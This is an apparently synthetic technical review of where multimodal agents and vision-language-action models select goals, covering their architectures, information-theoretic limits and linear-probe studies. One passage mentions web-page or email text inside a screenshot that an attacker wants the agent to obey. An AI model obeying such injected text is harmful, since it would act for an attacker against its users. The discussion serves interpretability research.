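# Where a Multimodal Agent Makes Its Decisions: Evidence from the Vision Encoder, the Projection and the Language Backbone

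## How an image becomes an action, and what "decision" can mean

A multimodal agent is a software system built around a neural network that takes in images and a written instruction and produces actions. Some agents operate a computer by receiving a screenshot and responding with a click or a keystroke. Others control a robot arm using camera images. Most were developed from vision-language models (VLMs), which take in images and text and produce text. A VLM trained further to output robot actions is called a vision-language-action model (VLA).

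A multimodal agent has several parts, often trained separately. A vision encoder turns the image into vectors. A small projection converts those vectors into inputs that a language model accepts, and the language backbone, a large transformer, processes them along with the instruction. Many robot models add a network called the action expert, which produces the movements. Somewhere along this chain, a picture of a cluttered table and a sentence about a red block turn into a reach toward the block. Anyone who wants to monitor the agent's internal activations for warning signs, or to change its behaviour without retraining it, needs to know where this happens.

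### One screenshot, step by step

An agent might receive a screenshot of a text editor and the instruction "Save the file". The vision encoder cuts the screenshot into a grid of small squares, called patches. LLaVA, an early open VLM with a simple design, uses 576 patches, in 24 rows of 24. Models built for screens use far more, because small text has to stay legible. The encoder is a transformer, so information passes between patches inside it. It outputs one vector per patch, which in LLaVA is a list of 1,024 numbers. The vector for the patch over the Save icon will reflect the icon's shape and colour, and some of its surroundings.

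The language backbone cannot use these vectors directly because its inputs are 4,096 numbers long. The projection, which many papers call the connector, converts them to that length. In LLaVA it is a two-layer network of 21 million parameters that handles each patch separately, so 576 vectors go in and 576 come out. Other VLMs also shorten the sequence. *Lost in Embeddings* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) compares LLaVA with two of them, Qwen2.5-VL and Idefics2. Qwen2.5-VL's projection merges every four neighbouring patches into one and passes on 144 vectors. Idefics2's projection is much larger, at 743 million parameters, and reduces 576 vectors to 64.

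The instruction takes a shorter route. A tokenizer splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a lookup table supplies a vector of 4,096 numbers for each. Image vectors and text vectors now have the same length and can go into a single sequence. Li and colleagues write the whole composition as

$$\mathrm{VLM}(x,\sigma)=\mathrm{LM}\big(\mathrm{FLAT}(\mathrm{CONN}(\psi(x)),\,\phi(\sigma))\big)$$

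The formula reads from the inside outward. The image $x$ is a grid of $M_1\times M_2$ patches, and the vision encoder $\psi$ returns one vector of length $D'$ per patch. The projection, CONN, turns these into $M_C$ vectors of length $D$, where $M_C$ is usually no larger than $M_1M_2$. The text $\sigma$ has $N$ tokens, and the lookup $\phi$ gives each token a vector of length $D$. FLAT joins the two sets end to end into a sequence of $M_C+N$ vectors, and the language backbone, LM, returns a probability for every possible next token. With LLaVA's sizes and a twelve-token instruction, the backbone receives 588 vectors, 576 of them from the image. The positions that hold image content are called visual tokens. Some VLMs, such as Llama 3.2, instead bring in the image through separate attention layers, but the robot models that researchers have examined most closely follow the formula at least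 as far as the backbone.

The backbone is a stack of layers, 32 in a typical model of LLaVA's size. Each position in the sequence has a running vector, the residual stream, which starts out as the input vector. Every layer reads this vector and adds to it twice. Leaving out some rescaling, the update at position $i$ is

$$\tilde h_i = h_i + \mathrm{Attn}_i(h_1,\dots,h_n), \qquad h_i^{\text{next}} = \tilde h_i + \mathrm{MLP}(\tilde h_i)$$

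Attention is the only operation that moves information between positions. For position $i$, it computes a "query" vector and compares it with a "key" vector from every position that $i$ can access. The match scores become weights that add up to one, and the layer adds the weighted sum of "value" vectors to the stream. The MLP, a small feedforward network, then processes each position separately. So to connect the word "Save" with the patch over the icon, attention in some layer has to carry information from one position to the other.

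Since layers add to the residual stream instead of replacing it, information that arrives at layer 3 may remain there unused until layer 20. Researchers also do most of their work on this stream. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to read some fact from it, activation patching overwrites it with the vector from another run, and attention knockout blocks one of the routes between positions. The available routes depend on the model. In most language models, a position receives information only from itself and earlier positions, so visual tokens receive nothing from an instruction that comes after them. *VLA-Trace* (Shi, Ren and colleagues, 2026) points out that the robot model $\pi_{0.5}$, unlike the older OpenVLA, lets image and instruction positions exchange information in both directions.

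After the last layer, a linear map turns the vector at the final position into a score for each token in the vocabulary. The model picks a token, appends it to the sequence and runs again.

### How the action leaves the model

A computer-use agent produces a line of text such as "click(412, 36)", token by token, and ordinary software then moves the pointer. The agent finishes the horizontal coordinate before it generates the first digit of the vertical one. If it first writes reasoning that names the icon it will click, the target may be settled many tokens before either number.

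General-purpose language models now control robots too. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), each model controls a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid on ten household and industrial tasks. The model gets five practice attempts at each task, and only its own written notes and code carry over to the test, which uses ten new scenes for every task. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), a company's index of robot-control systems, ranks language models first and second, ahead of every architecture designed for robot control. But the companies behind the leading language models keep the weights private, so outside researchers cannot examine the models' activations. Most of the evidence about internal mechanisms comes from smaller open models. The VLAs differ most in this last step.

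The simplest way to get a movement out of a VLM is to treat the movement as text. *OpenVLA* (2024) presents a 7-billion-parameter model of this kind, fine-tuned on 970,000 robot episodes. An action is seven numbers: three for the change in the gripper's position, three for its orientation and one for opening and closing. The developers took the range of each number in the training data, cut off the extreme 1% at either end, divided the rest into 256 equal bins and assigned each bin one of the 256 least-used tokens in the vocabulary. If sideways shifts in the data ran from −2 to +2 centimetres, a bin would be about 0.16 millimetres wide. The model outputs the seven tokens in order, and each can depend on the ones before it. The team found that further training the vision encoder on robot data was crucial, although VLM developers often freeze it. They suspected that the original features lacked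 the fine spatial detail that precise control requires.

Running a 7-billion-parameter network seven times for each small movement is slow. Kim, Finn and Liang (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models*, modified OpenVLA so that one pass produces a "chunk" of future movements. Their version, OpenVLA-OFT, receives empty placeholder vectors at the action positions, lets those positions attend to one another in both directions, and passes the final vectors through a small MLP that outputs the numbers directly, without bins. Training minimises the average absolute difference from the demonstrated movement (L1 regression). On LIBERO, a set of simulated table-top tasks used throughout this literature, the success rate rose from 76.5% to 97.1%, and the model produced actions 26 times as fast.

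A variant of the same model breaks the usual separation between the encoder and the instruction. On a two-armed robot with several cameras, Kim and colleagues saw policies latch onto chance regularities in the images and neglect the command. They averaged the instruction's word vectors, computed from that average a scaling vector $\gamma$ and a shifting vector $\beta$, and applied them inside every block of the vision encoder:

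$$\hat{\mathbf F} = (1+\gamma)\odot \mathbf F + \beta$$

where $\mathbf F$ holds the patch vectors and $\odot$ multiplies element by element. In this variant (OFT+), the image vectors already depend on the instruction before they reach the projection.

The other main family hands movement to an action expert trained by flow matching, a relative of the methods that generate images from noise. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, give the two equations that define it. Let $x_1$ be a demonstrated chunk of movements and $x_0$ a chunk of random noise of the same shape. Training mixes them in proportion $t$, between 0 and 1, and teaches the expert $v_\theta$ to predict the direction from noise to movement:

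$$x_t=(1-t)\,x_0+t\,x_1, \qquad \mathcal L=\mathbb E\,\big\|v_\theta(x_t,t,o)-(x_1-x_0)\big\|^2$$

Here $o$ is what the expert receives from the backbone. When the model runs, there is no demonstrated movement, so the expert starts from fresh noise and follows its own predictions in small steps. Suppose one number in the chunk starts at 0.9 and the right value is 0.2. The correct direction is then −0.7, and ten steps of −0.07 reach the right value. $\pi_{0.5}$ also uses ten steps.

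*$\pi_0$* (2024) introduced this kind of expert in a VLA, with 300 million parameters out of 3.3 billion. Its successor, $\pi_{0.5}$ (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025), has the same proportions. The backbone and the expert each have 18 layers. At each layer, the action positions attend to the backbone's positions and to one another, but the backbone's positions do not attend to the action positions, so information flows only from the backbone to the expert. *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$* (2025) builds on a later model in the series, which has a larger backbone (Gemma 3, with 4 billion parameters) and an expert with 860 million parameters.

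GR00T N1.7, NVIDIA's open model for humanoid robots, keeps the two networks further apart. The backbone runs first, and a separate 32-layer expert then takes in its output through cross-attention, with queries from the expert and keys and values from the backbone. Cross-attention layers alternate with layers where the action positions attend only to one another. According to Wulff and Cangelosi, the expert by default has access to the instruction's positions in only one layer out of four. SmolVLA (Shukor, Aubakirova and colleagues, 2025), a small model designed for cheap hardware, also alternates the two kinds of attention. It discards the upper half of the language model, on the grounds that the last layer does not always hold the best features for other tasks.

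| Model | Parameters | Vision encoder | Language backbone | Action output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 7B | SigLIP and DINOv2 (600M) | Llama 2 7B | 7 tokens, 256 bins each; one movement at a time |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 7B | as OpenVLA | as OpenVLA | MLP regression; 8 movements per pass on LIBERO |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 3.3B | SigLIP (400M) | Gemma (2.6B) | 300M flow-matching expert, shared attention; 50 movements |
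| GR00T N1.7 | 3B | SigLIP 2 | Cosmos-Reason2-2B (a VLM, encoder included) | 32-layer flow-matching expert, cross-attention |
| SmolVLA | 450M | SigLIP | SmolLM2, first 16 layers | flow-matching expert (about 100M), alternating attention; 50 movements |

The information on GR00T's encoder comes from NVIDIA's *GR00T N1.7 ApplePnP V1* (2026), the model card of a fine-tuned version. The models also take in the robot's joint positions at different points. $\pi_{0.5}$ and SmolVLA feed them to the backbone with the image and instruction, while GR00T feeds them to the action expert. GR00T's backbone is probably not where the arm's path is worked out, since it never receives the arm's position.

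### Four claims in one phrase

A paper that locates a model's decision in layer 20, for example, may mean any of four things. In one simple case, a robot sees a red block and a blue block with a bowl between them, and its instruction is "Put the red block in the bowl".

The weakest claim is that the needed information is present. The output of the vision encoder probably contains the position and colour of both blocks, and a probe could recover them. In the standard design it contains nothing about which block matters, because the encoder does not receive the instruction. The raw pixels and the instruction together already contain everything the action depends on, apart from the random noise in a flow-matching expert, and no layer can add information about the scene that its inputs lacked. "Present" therefore has to mean present in a form that a simple readout can recover. Even by that definition,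 the information will be present at many stages at once, for the blue block as much as for the red one.

Training history can make the presence of movement information in the backbone even more misleading. Black and colleagues first trained the $\pi_{0.5}$ backbone for 280,000 steps to output movements as discrete tokens, then attached the action expert, which does not attend to those tokens. If a probe found the coming movement in that backbone, the result might reflect a skill left over from the first phase rather than a step in producing the actual movement. For SmolVLA, by contrast, Shukor and colleagues froze the VLM and trained only the expert, so the backbone never learned anything about moving a robot arm.

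A stronger claim is that the information is used, meaning that changing it changes the action. The blue block's position may be easy to read off the visual tokens and still make no difference to an arm that passes nowhere near it. The same can happen with instructions. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, found that all five VLAs they studied encoded the instruction, but four gave it less weight than vision whenever the scene alone revealed the goal. Here, the scene has two blocks and one bowl, which don't reveal the goal, so the word "red" should affect the action.

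A layer can also contain information that the policy does not use. *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026) examines a policy whose action expert has a cross-attention connection to each of 36 backbone layers. A version trained with a connection only to layer 24 averaged 45.6% success in simulation, compared with 46.9% for the full model. A policy can therefore do almost as well at the task without the other 35 connections. This does not show how heavily the original model, which was trained with all 36, relies on each one.

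Use also has a weakness as a criterion for where a decision happens. The robot can't see without its vision encoder, so every visual task uses the encoder and each later stage that the image has to pass through. Knowing that a stage is used therefore doesn't tell us whether the robot chose red over blue there.

If the goal is selected at a given stage, both blocks are still candidates before it, and the network's state after it determines which one the arm will approach. A researcher could test this by running the robot again with "blue" in the instruction, recording the activations at that stage, and inserting them into the "red" run. If the goal is settled there, the arm should head for the blue block, wherever that block is in the "red" run. If the arm instead repeats its path from the "blue" run and closes where there is no block, the activations encoded a movement rather than a goal.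 In an ordinary VLA, selection can begin in the backbone at the earliest, once attention connects "red" with the visual tokens of the red block. In OFT+, it could begin sooner because the encoder already receives the instruction.

$\pi_{0.5}$ as Black and colleagues designed it makes part of this selection legible. Given an observation $o$ and an overall task $\ell$ such as "put away the dishes", the model first writes a subtask $\hat\ell$ such as "pick up the plate", and only then generates the movements $a$:

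$$\pi_\theta(a,\hat\ell \mid o,\ell)=\pi_\theta(a\mid o,\hat\ell)\;\pi_\theta(\hat\ell\mid o,\ell)$$

The overall task affects the movement only through the written subtask. Experiments on the model's internals sometimes omit this step. Shi and colleagues list the input of the $\pi_{0.5}$ they tested as camera images, a start marker, the task instruction and a newline, with no subtask, so in their setting any selection has to happen inside the activations. For GR00T N1.7, NVIDIA (2026) assigns task decomposition and multi-step reasoning to the backbone and motor commands to the expert. This is the intended design, and a trained network may not divide the work this way.

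The last claim is that the exact movement is fixed, including the height of the approach, the angle of the wrist and the moment the gripper closes. OpenVLA fixes these details one token at a time at the output. In OpenVLA-OFT, the backbone's final vectors determine them completely because the MLP that follows is deterministic. With a flow-matching expert, the same backbone activations can lead to different paths toward the same red block because the starting noise differs, and the path is not final until the last denoising step. Grant and colleagues conclude that the backbone selects the goal and the expert generates the movement in models where the two streams can be studied apart.

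All four claims about the red block can therefore be true at once, each of a different stage. The encoder's output contains the positions of both blocks, and the action expert uses the red block's position when it attends to the visual tokens. The model may select the red block over the blue one midway through the backbone, while the arm's path is not fixed until the expert's final step.

A robot also goes through this sequence many times in one task. $\pi_{0.5}$ outputs chunks of 50 movements at 50 per second, so each chunk covers about a second before new camera images arrive. Once the gripper is holding the red block, the image shows what the goal was, and deleting the instruction might change nothing. Kim and colleagues describe a similar task, in which the robot scoops a named ingredient into a bowl. The wording matters after the robot has picked up the spoon and has to move to one ingredient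 or another, and much less at other times. An experiment that blocks the instruction for a whole episode and reports only the success rate cannot distinguish a model that needs the instruction throughout from one that needs it for one second.

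## What the order of computation settles by itself

The order in which an agent's parts run limits where the agent can choose its goal, and we can work out some of these limits without an experiment. They hold only if each part receives the same inputs as in the standard design, and several current models depart from that design.

### Details that the backbone cannot recover

In the standard design, the backbone receives the screen only through the vision encoder and the projection. Let $Y$ be some fact about the screen, such as the last digit of an invoice total, and let $X$ be the vectors that leave the projection. The data-processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory, limits what any further computation $t$ can extract from them. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, state it as

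$$\mathrm{MI}(t(X);Y)\le \mathrm{MI}(X;Y)$$

where MI is mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. If totals of 412 and 417 dollars produce identical vectors at the projection's output, the backbone returns the same probabilities for both screens. It cannot be right about both, however many layers it has. *Position* (2025) applies this reasoning to VLMs that work through a problem in text after processing the image: extra computation on the text side will not bring back geometric detail that the projection has merged. An agent does have ways around the limit. It can zoom in and take another screenshot, which is a new input, and the instruction itself may mention the total.

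The inequality sets an upper limit on the information that can get through, but it does not show that a given model loses any. A projection that maps different inputs to different outputs loses nothing by this measure, and LLaVA's could do this because it expands each vector from 1,024 numbers to 4,096. The actual loss has to be measured, and Li and colleagues found that it helps predict where models struggle.

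The theorem also counts information that no practical reader could use. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message, which contains the sender's plans in full even though nobody without the key can predict anything from it. Decryption adds no information in the theorem's sense, yet it makes the plans readable. They therefore define usable information relative to a family $\mathcal V$ of permitted predictors:

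$$\mathrm{MI}_{\mathcal V}(X\to Y)=H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid\varnothing)-H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X)$$

$H_{\mathcal V}$ is the lowest average error (log loss) that any predictor in the family can reach, without $X$ in the first term and with it in the second. If the family consists of linear probes, this quantity can rise from one layer to the next.

*Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (Liu, Kamath and colleagues, 2025) reports such a rise in LLaVA-OneVision 7B. The paper tests the value vectors that the backbone's attention computes at image positions. In outlining the object that a phrase describes, the best of these had an overlap score of 64.8, compared with 59.6 for the projection's output. In matching corresponding points between two pictures, the scores were 46.1 and 36.9. Picking the best result from every layer and attention head favours the backbone somewhat. The backbone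 cannot have gained image details that the projection's output lacked, so it must have made what it received more accessible. A probe that improves with depth is therefore no evidence that new information about the image has arrived.

### Choices that need the instruction

An encoder that receives only the image returns the same vectors for a given screenshot whether the instruction is "Approve the request" or "Decline the request". If the two instructions require different clicks, the encoder's output cannot contain the choice between them. The same is true of a projection like LLaVA's, whose only input is the encoder's output.

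This is easy to miss in data, as a small example shows. A screen has two buttons, Approve and Decline, in random left-right order, and the instruction names one of them. Let the layout $Z$ be 0 if Approve is on the left and 1 if it is on the right. Let the instruction $I$ be 0 for Approve and 1 for Decline. The correct side $A$, 0 for left and 1 for right, is then $Z \oplus I$ (exclusive or), which is 0 when the two bits match and 1 when they differ.

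| Approve button | Instruction | $Z$ | $I$ | $A$ | Correct click |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| left | Approve | 0 | 0 | 0 | left |
| left | Decline | 0 | 1 | 1 | right |
| right | Approve | 1 | 0 | 1 | right |
| right | Decline | 1 | 1 | 0 | left |

Suppose both bits are uniform and independent, so that each row comes up a quarter of the time. Knowing the layout then says nothing about the click, since left and right remain equally likely. Knowing only the instruction is no better. Together they fix the click completely:

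$$\mathrm{MI}(Z;A)=0,\qquad \mathrm{MI}(I;A)=0,\qquad \mathrm{MI}(Z,I;A)=1\ \text{bit}$$

A probe on the encoder can recover the layout perfectly and will still predict the click only half the time.

Now suppose that 90% of the instructions say Approve. The click lands on the Approve button nine times out of ten, so a probe that recovers its position predicts the click with 90% accuracy. In bits, with $H$ for entropy,

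$$\mathrm{MI}(Z;A)=H(A)-H(A\mid Z)=1-0.469\approx 0.53$$

The encoder is the same as before, and no choice takes place in it. The probe's errors show this, because it is right on every Approve trial and wrong on every Decline trial. Its accuracy would fall to 50% on a test with equal numbers of each.

The instruction supplies the other 0.47 bits, but only to someone who already knows the layout. By itself it doesn't help predict which side the agent clicks, because Approve is equally likely to be on the left or the right. A researcher who measured separately how well each input predicts the click would credit the image with 0.53 bits and the instruction with none, and might wrongly conclude that the agent ignores its instructions, when in this example it follows them every time.

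So skewed data can make a decision appear to happen earlier than it does. A probe at a later stage is evidence of a choice only if its accuracy exceeds 90%, and the informative trials are the rare ones where the instruction is Decline.

### When the image gives the task away

Robot datasets are often more skewed than this. *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* (2025) gives the example of a drawer: if one is visible, the instruction probably involves opening or closing it. Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, state the consequence for an image $v$, an instruction $\ell$ and an action $a$:

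$$\mathrm{MI}(\ell;a\mid v)\le H(\ell\mid v)$$

Once the image is known, the information that the instruction adds about the action is at most the remaining uncertainty about the instruction. In the two-button example, where 90% of instructions call for Approve, this limit is 0.47 bits. If each scene always comes with the same task, the limit is zero.

When the correct action depends on the image alone, the argument against the encoder no longer applies. The encoder could in principle compute the action, and so could any later stage. Such tasks are common in robot benchmarks, and policies that Lian and colleagues trained without instructions did well on three of the four LIBERO suites. An experiment on these tasks can show how a policy produces a movement, but it can hardly show where the policy chooses between goals in response to an instruction.

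Training on skewed data may also move part of the decision into the vision encoder. Some developers, including OpenVLA's, fine-tune the encoder on action data. If nine out of ten demonstrations end on the Approve button, that training could make the encoder represent Approve more prominently. The model would then have an early default toward Approve, which an instruction to decline would override later. The default would contribute to the click, but the encoder still couldn't distinguish an Approve trial from a Decline trial.

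An instruction can also arrive as part of the image. A screenshot may show an email that reads "Please decline this request", or text on a web page that an attacker wants the agent to obey. The encoder then receives the layout and the instruction together, and the order of computation does not prevent it from combining them. Current encoders are trained extensively to read text. Qwen (2025), the developer of the VLM Qwen3-VL, collected or synthesised about 60 million samples for text recognition and updated the encoder in every stage of pretraining except the first. Experiments are needed to determine whether an encoder does more than transcribe such an instruction.

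### Designs that give the instruction to earlier parts

Some projections receive the text. In *InstructBLIP* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2023), the projection is a small transformer called the Q-Former. A fixed set of learned query vectors collects information from the encoder's output through cross-attention and interacts with the instruction's tokens through self-attention. The vectors that reach the backbone can therefore differ between Approve and Decline, although the encoder's output cannot. Withholding the instruction from the Q-Former lowered one version's accuracy on ScienceQA, a set of science questions, from 70.4% to 63.4%. Giving the projection the instruction evidently helps, but this result does not show how much of the selection happens there.

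Other designs put the instruction into the encoder. OpenVLA-OFT+ uses it to scale and shift the patch vectors, as described above. Kim and colleagues apply the same scaling to every patch. If a particular number in each vector is large wherever there is something red, the word "red" can amplify that number across the whole image. This would make the patches over a red block stand out without the instruction specifying a location. When they instead gave each patch its own scaling factor, the robot followed language poorly. *iGVLM* (2026) describes a VLM with similar scaling and shifting in every block of its encoder, and *Query-adaptive Recurrent Tokenization* (2026) lists several more models in which the query affects how the image is represented.

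In *Steerable Visual Representations*, Ruthardt, Gaur and colleagues (2026) compared image encoders that can use text with encoders that can't. They digitally added small objects to photographs of six kinds of scene, for example a fruit bowl to a kitchen, and used each encoder to find another picture of the same kind of scene with the same object. The standard encoder DINOv2 succeeded 43.7% of the time, and 96.0% with extra layers that let its patches attend to the object's name. When the researchers supplied the wrong name, accuracy fell by 48.3 percentage points for the modified encoder and did not change for the standard encoders CLIP and SigLIP. OpenVLA, $\pi_{0.5}$ and SmolVLA all use versions of SigLIP, so the argument that an encoder can't use an instruction it doesn't receive applies to their encoders as designed.

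### More than one way in for the image

The data-processing inequality applies only at a boundary that all the image information crosses. In LLaVA, the projection's output is such a boundary. In Qwen3-VL, image information reaches the backbone by four routes. The ordinary input comes from the encoder's final layer, and a scheme called DeepStack takes features from three intermediate levels of the encoder, passes them through their own projections, and adds them to the residual stream at the first three backbone layers. A detail missing from the ordinary input may still reach the backbone by another route, so the inequality holds only for the four routes taken together.

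In *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models*, Du, Nian and colleagues (2026) tested which route matters by giving the routes conflicting versions of a photograph, one with an object in red and the other with it in blue. In the 8-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL, changing the main input switched 65–74% of answers about the object's colour, and changing the later inputs switched none. In the original DeepStack model, changing the main input switched 5% of answers, and changing the later inputs switched 63%.

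The later routes in Qwen3-VL can make up for damage to the main one. When the researchers blurred the image on every route, both model sizes lost 50 percentage points of accuracy on a question about the direction of stripes. Restoring sharp features on the later routes alone brought back 48 points in the larger model but only 8 in the smaller. Someone who examined only the main input would have concluded that both models had lost the stripes. None of these routes gives the encoder the instruction, so it still cannot choose between Approve and Decline unless the instruction is in the image.

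A few models, including Fuyu, EVE and the newer NEO-ov (*From Pixels to Words*, 2026), have no separate vision encoder and feed image patches almost directly into the language model. In *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?*, Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026) trained matched models with and without an encoder. Without one, the vectors at image positions moved away from their starting values much earlier in the backbone, and the researchers conclude that the shallow layers act as an implicit encoder. Patches in these models attend to one another in both directions, but all other attention goes only to earlier positions. So if the image comes before the question, the question cannot affect the vectors at image positions, even though image and text share every layer.

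### Position in the sequence and depth in the network

A visual token is a position in the sequence, and it passes through every layer of the backbone. Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) point out in *Encoded but Unused* that most current VLMs place the image before the question. Attention in these models runs only backward, so a visual token at layer 30 contains no more information about the instruction than the encoder's output does. In the skewed two-button example, a probe on the visual tokens would predict the click correctly in 90% of trials at any depth, but fail on every Decline trial. The text token for "Decline", by contrast, can attend to both buttons in the first layer, so the choice could in principle take place there.

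Lian and colleagues apply this by adding 64 learned tokens to the sequence and passing only the vectors at those positions to the action expert. The tokens can hold only visual information if they come between the image and the instruction, but they can hold information from both if they come after the instruction. The layers and weights are the same in each case, so a layer number is not enough to locate a choice without a token position.

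Many computer-use agents reverse the usual order by putting the task at the start of the conversation and adding a new screenshot after every step. The visual tokens of each screenshot can then attend to the task, and to whatever the agent has already written, from the first backbone layer onward. Liu and colleagues measured the effect of placing text before an image in LLaVA-OneVision. With a sentence identifying the picture as a highway at night, the accuracy of labelling regions from the image positions rose from 63.4 to 68.2. Accuracy was 63.2 with an unrelated sentence and 62.1 with a false description, so the gain depended on the content of the text. Gains on their other tasks were below one point. These results show that the text affects the visual tokens, but not that a goal is selected there.

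In $\pi_{0.5}$, image and instruction tokens attend to each other, so their order doesn't matter. Shi and colleagues blocked the action positions from attending to the instruction, and the model still succeeded in 96.5% of LIBERO-Goal episodes. When they instead left that path open and blocked attention between image and instruction in the backbone, success fell to 11.5%. The visual tokens had probably absorbed information from the instruction before the action expert used them. A probe on $\pi_{0.5}$'s visual tokens may therefore be detecting the robot's goal, while the same probe on OpenVLA, where the image comes first, can detect only what can be inferred from the scene.

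## What can be read from the activations at each stage

The order of computation shows only what each stage of the model could contain. To find out what a stage does contain, researchers train linear probes on its activations and compare the results with the model's answers. Most of this work uses VLMs that answer questions about pictures, because the researcher knows the correct answers. When the model answers wrongly, a probe can help show whether the evidence was missing from the activations or present but unused. An agent that clicks the wrong button could have either fault, and each needs a different fix.

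### Training and scoring a linear probe

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a vision encoder's output contains the state of a checkbox in a screenshot. The researcher collects 2,000 screenshots, half of them with the box ticked, runs the encoder on each without changing its weights, and saves the vector $h$ at the patch over the checkbox. The probe converts this vector into a probability for each possible answer $y$:

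$$p(y\mid h)=\mathrm{softmax}(Wh+b)_y$$

$W$ has one row of weights per answer, and $b$ has one number per answer. With two answers and vectors of 1,024 numbers, the probe has 2,050 adjustable numbers. Training sets them to minimize the average of $-\log p(y_i\mid h_i)$ over the training screenshots. If the answer is a quantity, such as the horizontal position of a point in a chart, a linear regression replaces the classifier.

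The probe has to be tested on screenshots it was not trained on. A linear classifier in 1,024 dimensions can fit almost any labelling of 1,000 examples perfectly, even a random one, so a perfect score on the training data means very little. Researchers usually report either accuracy alongside the accuracy of guessing, or the AUROC, which is the probability that the probe scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

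A larger network might score higher than a linear probe, but it could do much of the computation itself. When a linear probe succeeds, a weighted sum of the activations is enough to recover the information, and the model's next layer could compute that sum too. In Xu and colleagues' terms, the probe estimates usable information for a deliberately weak family of predictors.

### Wrong answers with the evidence inside

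*Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) compared VLMs with a direct readout of their own vision encoders on tasks such as estimating depth and matching points between images. In the matching task, the model picks which of four marked points corresponds to a reference point. The direct readout performed well, but the full VLMs did much worse and sometimes fell almost to chance.

When Fu and colleagues probed the visual representations at every layer, accuracy stayed close to that of the encoder alone, which suggests that the evidence was not lost on the way through the model. Training extra vectors placed in front of the prompt helped only a little. The VLMs' multiple-choice answers also resembled those they gave without an image. The researchers conclude that the language model fails to use visual information that it could easily access, and relies instead on tendencies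 learned from its text training.

Results on charts are more mixed. In *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models*, Tartaglini, Grant and colleagues (2025) tested LLaMA-3.2 11B, LLaVA-OneVision 7B and InternVL3 14B on simple scatter plots. Each point had a unique combination of shape and colour, and its coordinates were whole numbers. All three models always counted correctly when there was one point and never did when there were 16. When the models were asked to list the coordinates of every point, LLaMA-3.2's accuracy fell from 91% on the simplest plots to 20% on crowded ones. LLaVA-OneVision also fell to 20%, while InternVL3 stayed near the maximum.

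The researchers then trained a separate probe at each layer for each of the 16 kinds of point, such as the red square. They kept 16 of the 64 grid positions out of the training data so that a probe could not succeed by memorising whole positions. The probes recovered the coordinates with 100% accuracy in all three vision encoders, but did less well in the language backbones. Accuracy dropped sharply in LLaVA-OneVision and never recovered, climbed gradually in LLaMA-3.2 without reaching the encoder's level, and stayed fairly high in InternVL3. InternVL3 also gave the best answers, but three models are too few to establish that models answer better when their backbones keep the coordinates readable.

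Tartaglini and colleagues place the main fault in the handoff between vision and language. A drop in a linear probe's accuracy is compatible with that, but it could also mean that the backbone stored the coordinates in a form that no weighted sum can recover. Their test of the later reasoning steps is easier to interpret. Giving LLaMA-3.2 and LLaVA-OneVision the correct coordinates as text substantially improved their answers about distances, averages and extreme values, so arithmetic was not the main problem in those steps.

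The same help made all three models worse at judging correlations, clusters and outliers in plots of 16 to 128 points. These tasks seem to depend on something other than a list of points, and finding the coordinates intact with a probe does little to explain why models fail at them. Training on up to 100,000 examples of both kinds of task raised overall accuracy by 18.5 to 23.5 percentage points, to between 77.7% and 85.9%.

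### Missing evidence and unused evidence

Veikherman and colleagues estimated how many errors are *representation failures*, in which the model's visual representations lack the evidence for the correct answer, and how many are *utilisation failures*, in which the evidence is present but the model still answers wrongly. They asked LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B questions such as "What is the color of the traffic light?" about 6,074 photographs in which annotators had marked the objects and listed their properties. The models chose from 11 colours, 15 materials or 5 shapes.

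Their probe, VELens, works on the visual tokens inside the backbone. At every layer it applies the linear map that normally turns the backbone's final vector into scores for the next token. This technique, known as the logit lens, ranks the whole vocabulary at each visual token. If the traffic light is red, the word "red" should rank above the names of other colours at the patches that cover it. For visual token $k$ at layer $l$, the score is

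$$s_l(k)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal T^-|}\sum_{u\in\mathcal T^-}\mathbb 1\{\mathrm{rank}_l(k,u)>r_l(k,\mathcal T^+)\}$$

where $\mathcal T^+$ holds the spellings of the correct answer, $r_l$ is the best rank among them, and $\mathcal T^-$ holds the tokens for the other answers. If "red" is 300th in the vocabulary and 36 of the 40 tokens for other colours come after it, the score is 0.9. VELens averages the scores over the object's patches, which gives one number per layer, and a logistic regression turns these numbers into a verdict on whether the evidence is there.

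A second probe tests whether the model's activations locate the object. An error counts as a utilisation failure only if both probes are positive. The best combination of the two had an AUROC of 0.95 for LLaVA and 0.91 for Qwen. On the properties alone, ordinary linear probes did nearly as well as the rank-based probe (0.93 against 0.97 for colour in LLaVA), but they need training examples of every colour. A version of VELens can test for a colour absent from its training data.

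By this measure, 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's were utilisation failures. The probes make mistakes too, so the team derived limits on the true share, $\mu$. They added noise to the object in each photograph, enough to weaken the evidence but not enough to change the correct answer, and counted how often the probe then failed to find it. Let $N$ be the share of errors in which the probe finds no evidence in the original photograph, and $N_-$ the share in which it finds none after the noise. The lower bound is

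$$\mu\ \ge\ 1-\frac{N}{N_-}$$

The bound assumes that when the evidence is absent, the probe finds nothing at least as often as it does on the noisy photographs. Errors without evidence make up a share $1-\mu$ of all errors, so the probe must find nothing in at least a share $N_-(1-\mu)$ of all errors. The observed share $N$ therefore cannot be smaller than $N_-(1-\mu)$, and rearranging gives the bound.

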